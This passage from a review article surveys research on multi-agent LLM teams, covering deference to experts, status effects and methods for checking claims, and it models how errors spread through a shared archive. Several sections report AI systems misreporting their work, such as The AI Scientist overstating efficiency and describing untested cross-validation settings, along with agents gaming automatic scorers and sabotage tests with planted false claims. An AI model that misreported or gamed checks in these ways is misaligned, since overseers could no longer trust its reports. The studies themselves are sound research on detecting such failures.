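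Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so the conflict can be avoided. Anthropic didn't measure the conflict directly, which would have required making the same agents more sceptical and rerunning both tests. The distinction also fails where reports don't overlap, because a liar who is the only source on a subject looks exactly like an honest agent who is the only one to know something.

### Compromising with an expert

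Knowing which member to trust should make the problem easier. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with two classic teamwork exercises, in which a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. They made one agent an expert by giving it the official reasoning about each item. The error is the total distance, in places, between the team's ranking and the official one:

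| Team | Error, Moon | Error, sea |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Four experts | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| One expert and three others, expert not named | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| One expert and three others, expert named | 25.4 | 30.6 |

A group of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did little harm. Telling the others who the expert was made almost no difference, even though the instructions told them to adopt the expert's whole ranking and not to compromise.

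The transcripts show agents compromising anyway. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater didn't deserve a higher place, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in suits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises that Pappu and colleagues analysed, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, and teams that deferred more to the expert did better. These are only correlations, but they fit the fact that averaging an expert's answer with worse ones tends to make it less accurate.

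Averaging works well when errors cancel out, but here one agent knows the answer, and averaging pulls the group away from it. If the expert correctly puts an item in twelfth place and three others put it fourth, the average is sixth. If seven others put it fourth, the average is fifth. Teams in the experiments also fell further behind the expert as they grew from two agents to four and eight.

Compromise also limits the damage a hostile member can do. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results barely got worse. They ran each version only three times, but the finding points to the same conflict as Anthropic's tests, since a team that gives little weight to any lone member will resist experts as well as saboteurs.

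Stronger instructions can change this behaviour. When agents were told to copy the expert's ranking by default, their error on the Moon exercise fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. This closed two-thirds of the gap with the expert, but mostly by making the discussion pointless. The agents in these exercises ran on small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

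The evidence from stronger models is less damning than the paper's headline claim that teams fall up to 41.1% short even when they know who the expert is. The 41.1% figure comes from teams that did not know who the expert was, and it measures their shortfall from an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member does. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the actual team scored 28%, its best member alone scored 29%, and the ideal team would have scored 47.5%.

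When the researchers told the team which member was best for each question, its score rose to 36%. Teams with this help beat their best single model on four of five benchmarks, each with 100 questions. But the researchers needed the answers to identify that member, so a working team would not have the same help. Without it, teams scored slightly below their best member on four benchmarks and about ten points below on the fifth.

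### Status and evidence

Without an answer key, agents have to judge one another by cues such as confidence or fluency. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent made a decision after reading five peers' opinions. Wrong peers did more damage when they argued at greater length or ran on a more capable model. But a longer or cleverer argument may contain more convincing reasons, so these results don't isolate the effect of the source.

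*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) treats a message as a piece of evidence plus signals about its sender, such as status, confidence and past reliability. Das and Roy kept the evidence the same and changed only the sender's status. Agents accepted weak, incorrect evidence 16% of the time from a low-status sender and 42% of the time from a high-status one. Status had a smaller effect on strong, correct evidence, where acceptance rose from 80% to 87%.

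This need not harm a group if its most influential members are also its most accurate. Das and Roy measure the match with a rank correlation between each agent's influence and its accuracy when working alone. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. With four agents, swapping two adjacent agents in one of two identical rankings lowers Spearman's correlation, the usual form, from 1 to 0.8.

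They built groups of four agents from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. After measuring how accurate each agent was alone, they assigned influence to match that accuracy, to ignore it, or to reverse it. The table gives the change in the group's accuracy after three rounds of discussion, in percentage points:

| Influence | Rank correlation | Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
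|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches accuracy | 0.58 | +5.0 | +3.5 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Ignores accuracy | 0.04 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| Reverses accuracy | −0.51 | −5.4 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −0.8 |

A hierarchy can therefore help or harm a group, depending on which agent is at the top. The most influential agent had a similar share of the influence in groups that gained (68%) and groups that lost (74%), so the concentration of influence doesn't explain the difference. The same pattern held in groups of 2 to 16 agents.

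The gains are measured against the group's own accuracy before discussion, so they don't show that a well-ordered group beats its best member. Das and Roy also knew how accurate each agent was before they assigned influence. A working population would have to estimate this, for example with reputation scores.

On GPQA, the effects were close to zero. Perhaps even the best of these models could rarely recognise or explain a right answer to such hard questions, in which case more influence would do little to spread right answers. The reported precision is hard to believe. The interval for the gain of 0.1 points runs from about 0 to 0.3, yet GPQA has fewer than 600 questions, so a single question changes the score by about 0.2 points. The direction of the larger effects deserves more trust than their exact size, and stronger models may respond to status differently.

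### Letting evidence limit status

Das and Roy also tested a rule called evidence-gated updating, which reduces the influence of a sender's status when the evidence doesn't support the sender's claim. Suppose a senior agent reports a total of 50, but its working adds 20 and 25. An agent that follows status might switch to 50. Under the rule, it should give that status little weight because the working supports 45. The agent could still change its answer if the working supported the senior agent's claim.

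The rule removed most of the harm that reversed influence had caused. On MMLU-Pro, a loss of 5.4 points became a gain of 1.0, and on TruthfulQA, a loss of 3.9 became a gain of 0.6. On school mathematics, the loss shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. But all three results were still far below the gains from giving accurate agents more influence, so the rule limits damage better than it uses a group's best members.

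The rule also depends on agents being able to judge the evidence. Das and Roy describe the rule in words but don't specify how an agent should do this. Hu found that an agent's own signals are an imperfect guide to which changes are harmful. When the sender shows its working, the agent can sometimes find an error, such as a sum that doesn't add up. But a claim about an unfamiliar scientific result may give the agent nothing to check, leaving it little to judge by except the sender's status.

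## Which kinds of checking can stop a false consensus?

Agents that can't judge a claim can submit it to a separate check. How much this helps depends on what decides the verdict. A proof checker applies fixed rules regardless of what any agent thinks. At the other extreme, a reviewer that runs on the same model as the author and reads the same notes adds little more than a second opinion of the same kind. Tests, retrieved documents and independent arbiters fall between these extremes.

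Researchers at Berkeley studied why groups of agents fail, using about 1,642 records of their work. Their classification, MAST, has three main categories, which Xie and colleagues list as flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the system and task, and that 44.2% of failures came from misreading the task or dividing it badly. Misalignment between agents accounts for some of the other 55.8%, so missing or weak checks must account for less than that. But a good check might also catch failures that had other causes.

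### Proof checkers

Lean is a program that checks proofs written by people or AI models in its own programming language.

A large release of mathematics by OpenAI shows what this kind of check can settle. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean.

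Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign if the code covered that step. The withdrawals don't show how many errors remain in the other manuscripts without code, since one day is a short time to read hundreds of papers. They also don't show whether groups of agents produce reliable mathematics, because a single unreleased model wrote all the manuscripts.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still check that this statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless version might use Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

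Someone would probably notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version also required a to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that this code did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

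Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used an AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is the proof itself, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to compare the formal statements with the originals.

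Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the Xena author could compile it only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in the part that decides whether a proof is valid. But for a population of agents, the formal statement of the theorem is probably a weaker point than Lean. Agents that write the statement themselves could agree on a wrong one and then prove it correctly.

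### Tests and measurements

Few claims outside mathematics have formal proofs, but agents can often check a claim by running a program or measuring something. The result can still mislead them if they test the wrong thing.

Rasheed and colleagues describe two such cases from The AI Scientist, the company Sakana's system for planning experiments, running them and writing papers. In one, the goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but used more computation, so it missed the goal. The measurements were real, but the system's paper presented the method as an improvement in efficiency and cited the accuracy figures as evidence.

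In the other case, the plan called for cross-validation, which splits a dataset into k parts and tests a model on each part in turn. The system was supposed to try several values of k. After revisions, its code in effect tested only one, but the paper still described them all. The code ran without errors, so a check only for crashes would have passed it.

A passing result can mislead for another reason too, as agents sometimes find ways to satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the intended work.

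### Retrieved evidence

Agents can check claims about the world by looking for documents that support or contradict them. This can expose an invented source or a claim that the published evidence contradicts. But another model usually has to judge whether a document supports the claim. The check can fail if the document is wrong or the model misjudges it.

Search tools make misjudgements more likely because they often rank documents by how closely their subject matches the query. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a search for the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y will find papers that mention both, including ones that refute the claim. ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that used different catalysts or starting materials. In DeepTRACE, an audit of research systems, the share of accurate citations ranged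 from 40% to 80%.

### Requiring evidence before a change of mind

A system can also require certain evidence before an agent may revise its answer. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, proposes that developers write down in advance which kinds of evidence permit which changes. A program called a router stores each agent's official answer. When an agent tries to change its answer, the router looks for evidence that has passed a validity check and meets one of the developers' conditions, such as a tool result that contradicts the current answer. If it finds such evidence, it changes the answer and records the justification. Otherwise the answer stays the same, although the router may lower the confidence attached to it.

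Agents can still try to persuade one another, but persuasion alone can't change the official record. Das and Roy's evidence-gated updating has a similar aim, but the agent itself weighs the evidence.

Alqithami proves that if no valid evidence arrives and the router works correctly, an agent's leading answer never changes and its confidence never rises. Agents therefore can't talk one another into a new mistake, but they also keep any mistake they started with.

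In a test on 3,000 questions, the rule blocked beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. GPT-4o was right 72.4% of the time alone and 69.8% after it had seen peers' answers and reflected on them. The agents had no evidence to offer, so the rule blocked all 697 changes of answer. Of these, 327 were harmful, 249 were beneficial, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Blocking them all returned accuracy to 72.4%.

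Alqithami also tested the contract with evidence available, using 200 scientific claims. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, decided whether research supported each claim, contradicted it, or left the question open. It then read three messages arguing for a different answer. A search program supplied passages from research abstracts, and a separate classifier judged whether they supported the claim. The contract accepted the model's new answer only if it matched the classifier's verdict and the model had cited the document behind that verdict.

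| What the model received | Rule for accepting its new answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | None | 49.0% |
| Persuasive messages | None | 23.5% |
| Retrieved passages | None | 61.5% |
| Passages and messages | None | 33.5% |
| Passages and messages | Must cite any retrieved document | 33.5% |
| Passages and messages | Full contract | 53.0% |

The messages greatly reduced accuracy even when the model also had the passages. Requiring a citation didn't help, because the model could cite a document that didn't support its answer. The full contract recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to the messages. But the model got only eight more of the 200 claims right than it had in its first answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model did best when it had the passages without the messages.

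These messages always opposed the model's first answer, as did the peers in Hu's experiments, so ordinary peers would probably do less harm. A better classifier might also have helped, since only 51% of the definite verdicts from the one used were correct in a trial on separate claims.

Pieces of evidence can share errors just as agents can. In a simulation with 25 agents, Alqithami supplied five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of pointing to the wrong answer. The contract required at least three pieces on the same side. Agents ended up right 91.5% of the time when the errors were independent, but 84.0% when a single error affected all five pieces. Each piece had a different issuer, so counting issuers would not have revealed the shared error.

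A stricter contract, which required all five pieces to agree, gave no extra protection against the shared error. When the errors were independent, it lowered accuracy to 51.1%, because all five pieces are right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and agents without enough evidence kept their first answers, most of which were wrong.

Simulated agents that followed the evidence without any contract did exactly as well as those under the three-piece rule. Agents that also took in their neighbours' opinions reached only 81.7% when the errors were independent. The contract's benefit therefore came from keeping out unsupported opinions, and it didn't improve how agents used the evidence.

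Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a more detailed record that would store each belief's strength, uncertainty, supporting evidence, source reliability, and vulnerability to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" would limit or reject large belief changes that rest on little evidence. The system would also give less weight to agreement within a group if the members' sources overlapped or their messages looked coordinated.

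This last feature is the one aimed at false consensus, and it is still a proposal. A prototype reduced the share of unsafe outcomes on a deception benchmark from 67.9% to 8.2%, and stopped the attacks in a test of agents' tools and memory. Neither test measured agreement within a group. The researchers also ran simulations, but these were based on behaviour they had assumed in advance.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

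An arbiter is an agent that stays out of the discussion and chooses among the group's answers. Because it stayed out, it may notice a mistake that the majority repeated without examining it. But its verdict is still a model's opinion, and it will tend to miss errors that it shares with the other agents. It may also favour the majority if it can see how many agents gave each answer.

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the arbiter a narrower task. Their program, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and arranges them in a tree. Agents that reason alike follow the same path, and the tree forks where their reasoning differs. At each fork, the auditor reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with better support. If the choice is unclear,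 it keeps several branches open and compares the complete solutions at the end.

In one example, the majority solved a problem about pizzas by adding the cheese and pepperoni slices, although the two kinds of pizza came in different sizes. The auditor rejected this reasoning at the faulty step. Finding such an error can be easier than solving the whole problem. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on past cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, to make it less likely to side with the majority.

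In tests with five kinds of agent group on four benchmarks, the method scored on average 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than a majority vote, depending on the kind of group, and 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than a judge that read the full solutions. It also processed about 45% less text than the judge.

The method matters most when the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right, where a majority vote always fails. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65% of these cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 82% on the AMC, a mathematics competition. The ordinary judge was right in 73% of the AMC cases. Its GSM8K result is unclear because the paper's table gives 6.7%, but the text describes a gap of about nine points, which would imply roughly 56%.

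AgentAuditor also overturned some correct majorities, 2.7% of them on GSM8K and 8.3% on the AMC problems. It therefore beats voting on the AMC problems only if correct majorities are less than about ten times as common as cases where only a minority is right. On GSM8K, the limit is about 24 times. Stronger models produce fewer wrong majorities, so the method helps them less. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents already scored about 93% on GSM8K by voting, and AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

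The method also misses any mistake that every agent makes, because the auditor only examines forks in the tree and a shared mistake creates no fork. Even when the agents disagree, the auditor can only choose among their answers, so the ceiling that Chen measured still applies.

### Review by similar agents

Many systems assign one agent to review another's work, often using the same model for both. A reviewer can catch careless slips, contradictions, and conclusions that don't follow from the author's notes. But Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewers often see only the evidence the author collected. Such reviewers can confirm that the report matches the evidence, but not that the evidence is right.

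Suppose an agent misreads the heading of a sales table, taking thousands for millions, and writes "$40 million" in its notes when the true total is $40,000. It then writes a report from its notes. A reviewer compares the report with the notes, finds that they agree, and approves the figure. Two agents now appear to support the figure, although neither has checked it against the table. A reviewer that opened the table could have caught the mistake, especially if it ran on a different model that was less likely to misread the heading in the same way.

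The AI Scientist's automated reviewer showed the same weakness on the system's paper about training efficiency. It checked that the paper was consistent, for example that the results matched the methods, but not that the chosen measurements tested the original goal.

Asking agents to review their own messages seems to help even less. Xie and colleagues tested this by planting a false claim in a group. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, self-review kept it out of the final result in only 1% to 19% of runs, depending on the framework and the disguise.

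### Tracking where claims come from

Provenance is a record of where a claim came from and which other claims depend on it. Reviewers can use it to trace a claim back to the original evidence and to find what to recheck when a claim turns out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI's sign error also affected two other papers.

Ordinary logs don't provide this. They may list the searches an agent ran and the documents it opened, but not which passage supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for research agents that would make each important claim traceable. It has four measures:

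- how many claims have links to evidence
- whether the evidence really supports them
- whether the report reveals conflicting evidence
- how much effort a reader needs to check it all

The perspective paper also proposes storing the original requirements in a structured form, so that a program could check the finished work against them. Such a check might have caught the missing values of k in the cross-validation case.

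Xie and colleagues built and tested a system that tracks claims while agents are still working. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims, and compares them with the claims it has already confirmed. If a new claim follows from the confirmed ones, the system lets it through. If it contradicts them, the system returns the message to the sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. After a set number of failed rewrites, it removes the claim and sends the rest of the message.

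Most new claims in open-ended work would probably fit neither case. The system has three modes for handling them. The fastest mode labels them uncertain and passes them on. The balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as those that write summaries or make decisions. The strict mode checks them all. To check a claim, the system searches for evidence and has a model judge the claim.

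The researchers planted false claims in three frameworks, sometimes stated plainly and sometimes disguised as company policy or a security fix. They compared their system with self-review and with two existing defences, one that screens whole messages and one that restricts which agent may act next. The table gives averages over all these conditions. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.

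| Defence | Final result free of the planted error | Usable result free of the planted error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Screening whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Restricting who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

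The two existing defences often kept the error out by preventing the group from finishing its work. Claim tracking mostly avoided this, because it could send back or remove one false claim and keep the rest of the message.

Xie and colleagues report that their defence prevented the error in at least 89% of runs, but that is the average for its fastest mode. In one framework, that mode succeeded in only 58% of runs when the false claim was disguised as company policy. The average also includes plainly stated claims, which agents usually ignored even without a defence. For the disguised claims alone, the average is about 86%.

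The system needed to block false claims as well as detect them. When it could only detect them, the final result was free of the error in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any defence. A warning that nobody has to act on may therefore achieve very little.

The researchers planted these errors and built the knowledge base that the system checked claims against. Mistakes that agents make on their own may be harder to catch, especially on subjects where no such reference exists. The system also relies on claims it has already confirmed, so if it confirms a false one, it will accept whatever follows from that claim and send back any message that contradicts it.

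## How accurate must checking be for shared work to improve?

In a shared archive, an error that gets past the checker can spoil later work that relies on it. The checker therefore has to stop errors faster than the population multiplies them.

### A shared archive with an imperfect checker

A small model shows roughly how accurate checking must be. It is an invented illustration with numbers chosen for simplicity, not a published result.

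Agents produce results in generations, starting from an archive of true results. Each new result builds on three results picked at random from the previous generation. It is wrong if any of the three is wrong; otherwise it has a 10% chance of containing a new error. A checker then accepts or rejects each result, and the next generation builds only on accepted results.

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that a checker accepts. Let r be this rate divided by the rate at which the checker accepts right results. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong results and 80% of right ones has an r of 0.25. A checker that accepts everything, or decides by tossing a coin, has an r of 1.

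Suppose that a share x of one generation's accepted results is false. The share of new results that are wrong before checking is

w = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − x)³

and the false share after checking is

x(next) = r × w / (r × w + 1 − w)

With r = 0.5, for example, the first 100 results include 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. The checker keeps five wrong results for every 90 right ones, so about 5% of the accepted results are false. Repeating the calculation gives the false share in later generations:

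| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no useful check) | 10% | 34% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 13% | 26% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 19% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The threshold is at about r = 0.22. Below it, the false share settles at a steady level, and above it, the archive eventually fills with errors. The threshold is this low mainly because each result has three inputs. If every generation is the same size, each result feeds three later ones on average, so a false result produces more than one false successor on average when r is above one third. The steady supply of new errors lowers the threshold from one third to about 0.22.

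In a population just above the threshold, the false share can stay low for a long time. With r = 0.25, it is only 10% after five generations, but it reaches 40% after 15 and 69% after 17. The outcome also depends on the initial false share. With r = 0.2, an archive that starts more than about 27% false will still collapse, whereas with r = 0.05 it can recover even from 70%.

A low false-acceptance rate isn't enough. A strict checker that accepts 5% of wrong results but only 20% of right ones has an r of 0.25, which is too high. A more lenient checker that accepts 10% of wrong results and 90% of right ones has an r of 0.11, and it rejects far fewer right results.

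### Changing the assumptions

The threshold of 0.22 depends on the rate of new errors and the number of inputs per result. The threshold rises to 0.30 if new errors occur 1% of the time and falls to 0.14 if they occur 30% of the time. With five inputs per result, it falls to 0.13. With only one input, even a checker with r = 0.5 holds the false share at 11%.

Keeping old work slows the decline but doesn't change the threshold. If agents draw equally on every earlier generation, including the original true one, the fourth generation is 16% false instead of 47% at r = 0.5. The false share still keeps rising, because the newer generations gradually outweigh the original. Guaranteeing a supply of true material helps more. If one of the three inputs always comes from a trusted source, the threshold rises to 0.34.

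Correcting results later can help as much as checking them better at the start. If agents find and remove 60% of the false results in each generation before anyone builds on them, a checker with r = 0.5 performs like one with r = 0.2. Correcting a result after others have built on it helps less, unless someone also traces and removes the work that depends on it.

A wrong input may also do no harm, for instance when an agent cites a result without needing it. If each wrong input spoils the new result only half the time, the share of false results no longer rises to 100%, but settles at 24% with r = 0.5 and at 81% with no useful check.

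The model generously assumes that a checker is as likely to catch an inherited error as a new one. But a reviewer who reads only the new reasoning will find nothing wrong with a sound argument from a false premise. Suppose a checker accepts all correct results and only 5% of new errors, but never notices inherited errors. The share of false results then rises from 0.6% to 2%, 8%, 25% and 60% over five generations, even though the checker would appear to be far below the threshold if tested only on new errors.

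### How far back a check must go

*Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) models shared work such as scientific papers and software libraries. Each new result builds on one earlier result, and popular results are more likely to be chosen. With probability p, the person adding a result checks the chain behind it, up to k links back. If they find an error, they mark everything on the path between the error and the new result as false, and nobody builds on those results again.

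In the simplest version, the archive starts with a single error and nobody adds another. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that the error and all its effects eventually disappear if p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5. They can survive forever if p is 1/4 or less, however deep the checks go, or if checks go back only two links, even when almost everyone checks. The proofs don't settle what happens when p is between 1/4 and 6/7.

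Checks that are frequent and deep enough eliminate the effects of each error even when new errors keep arriving. The share of undetected false results then stays within a constant multiple of ε(1 − p), where ε is the chance that a new result contains an error of its own. Most remaining errors are recent, and few results depend on them yet.

*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to results with several inputs and to archives where an adversary sometimes adds material. Errors can still survive whenever the population checks less often than it errs (p < ε). If each result has at least three inputs, frequent checks that go back only two links can eliminate errors, at least when popular results attract more followers. Extra inputs only added risk in the illustration above, but here they also give a checker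 more routes to an old error, and finding it stops others from building on it.

Both papers assume that checks never reject a true result. Brandenberger and colleagues allow checks to miss errors, provided that p times the chance of noticing an error is high enough, but each check must have an independent chance of noticing one. Ten independent checks that each catch half of all errors would together miss about one error in a thousand, but ten copies of one model with the same blind spot could miss half. Correlated errors therefore matter as much for checkers as for voters.

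### Models trained on their own output

There is more research on a similar question about training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of model collapse, in which each successive model's output drifts further from the original data and loses variety.

This result assumes that developers discard the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. However, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which even a small proportion of synthetic data harmed performance. It also cites studies that calculate the best mix of synthetic and fresh real data.

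Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a model that learns to sort examples into two classes from labels written by another model. A share p of the labels is wrong, and an imperfect checker removes some of them. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1 / (1 + r)

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above this value, where r has the same meaning as in the archive model. The condition simply says that right labels must outnumber wrong ones after checking. With r = 0.5, training succeeds even if 60% of the original labels are wrong. The shared archive collapsed with the same r although agents made new errors only 10% of the time.

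The difference arises because training averages over many labels, so a correct majority can outweigh scattered errors, much as in Condorcet's theorem. But an agent that builds on three results, without averaging them, needs all three to be right.

Feng and colleagues also trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. When the model produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% of the correct answer in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that close in only 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer without rating it highest, so a checker was needed to find it. A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. In a second experiment, on news summaries written by Llama-2, selecting the training data with the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than letting Llama-2 select its own.

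Yi and colleagues study a model that is retrained repeatedly on data filtered by a checker. The checker has an imperfect estimate of the truth and accepts data close to it. The first rounds of retraining help because filtering removes random noise, but in the long run the model converges on the checker's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter checker changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges on.

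They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became sharper with a checker and degraded badly without one. Yi and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which selecting data by a reward raised the average reward but eventually destroyed diversity, so a checker that prevents a collapse in quality can still cause a collapse in diversity.

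By late 2026, researchers were asking how strict a checker should be. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) varies the checker's threshold and the noise in the synthetic data relative to the original model's error. It also cites evidence that a checked subset of synthetic data can sometimes train a better model than a full set of human-written data.

The comparison with agents sharing an archive is useful for one lesson in particular, that a population filtered by a biased checker may come to agree with the checker instead of the truth. But it fails in several ways:

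- Training spreads each error thinly across a model's weights, while an archive keeps it as a separate claim that agents can trace and delete.
- Model collapse is largely a loss of rare cases and variety, which can happen without any single output being false.
- Agents with fixed weights keep what they learned in training, however bad the archive gets, and can run a new test or look at the original data.
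- Keeping the original data can limit errors in training, but in the archive model it only delays them, because one false input is enough to spoil a result.

### What AI reviewers catch

Several 2026 studies measured how well AI reviewers judge research by agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

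The agents' own reviews, written by a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They also made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. For one paper, both the human reviewer and the self-review complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied. For the other, both objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

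The self-reviews were still too mild. They mostly rated papers "Weak Reject" when the experts considered them far below the standard, and they listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. One of the outside AI review tools the agents used recommended accepting early drafts.

These results are not enough to estimate r. The self-reviewer accepted neither of two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the test included no good papers, so we can't calculate how often the self-reviewer accepts good work. Also, the experts were judging whether the papers deserved publication, and they might reject an honest negative result because it is uninteresting, even if it isn't false.

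Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested error detection more directly in *DiscoveryAgent*. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems that had worked on classifying variable stars. A Claude model altered 25 of the claims, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. An audit agent using GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of altered claims.

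They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of altered claims caught with the share of accusations that were correct:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + falsely accused)

On claims from DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, the auditor's F1 was 0.965 when the auditor could search the full research record, including code and intermediate results. When it could read only the report, its F1 fell to 0.268.

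Because exactly half the claims were altered, these scores put limits on r. An F1 of 0.965 means that the auditor missed fewer than two of the 25 altered claims on average, so r was at most about 0.07. When the auditor had only the report, it missed at least 17, and r was at least about 0.85. In the archive model, the false share would stay at about 1% with an r of 0.07, but would reach 63% within three generations with an r of 0.85. Whether this auditor's r is below the threshold therefore depends on what the auditor can inspect.

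These limits apply only to errors introduced by altering a claim. An auditor can catch an inflated figure by comparing it with the original in the record, but that comparison won't reveal a mistake in the analysis that produced the original. Queen and colleagues treated every unaltered claim as right. They also counted "uncertain" verdicts as not flagged, so a population that withheld uncertain claims would have a different r.

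Even some inserted errors were hard to find. A coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and a warning about this was removed from its record. All three auditors missed the removal, although the evidence was in the record, scattered across separate experiments.

Audit agents also helped people find errors, though less than the reported 14-fold increase suggests. That figure comes from a study in which eight machine-learning researchers each spent up to an hour checking a paper with 36 inserted errors. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 on average, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. People with the agent still missed about 90% of the errors, perhaps because they had to decide where to look, whereas the automated auditors worked through a fixed list of claims.

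Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that agents produced on their own in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, such as a report describing a method that the agent never ran. The agents' common weakness was failing to check their results against their evidence and revise them. An AI judge with access to all the files then looked for the same patterns in 50 runs that human experts had labelled.

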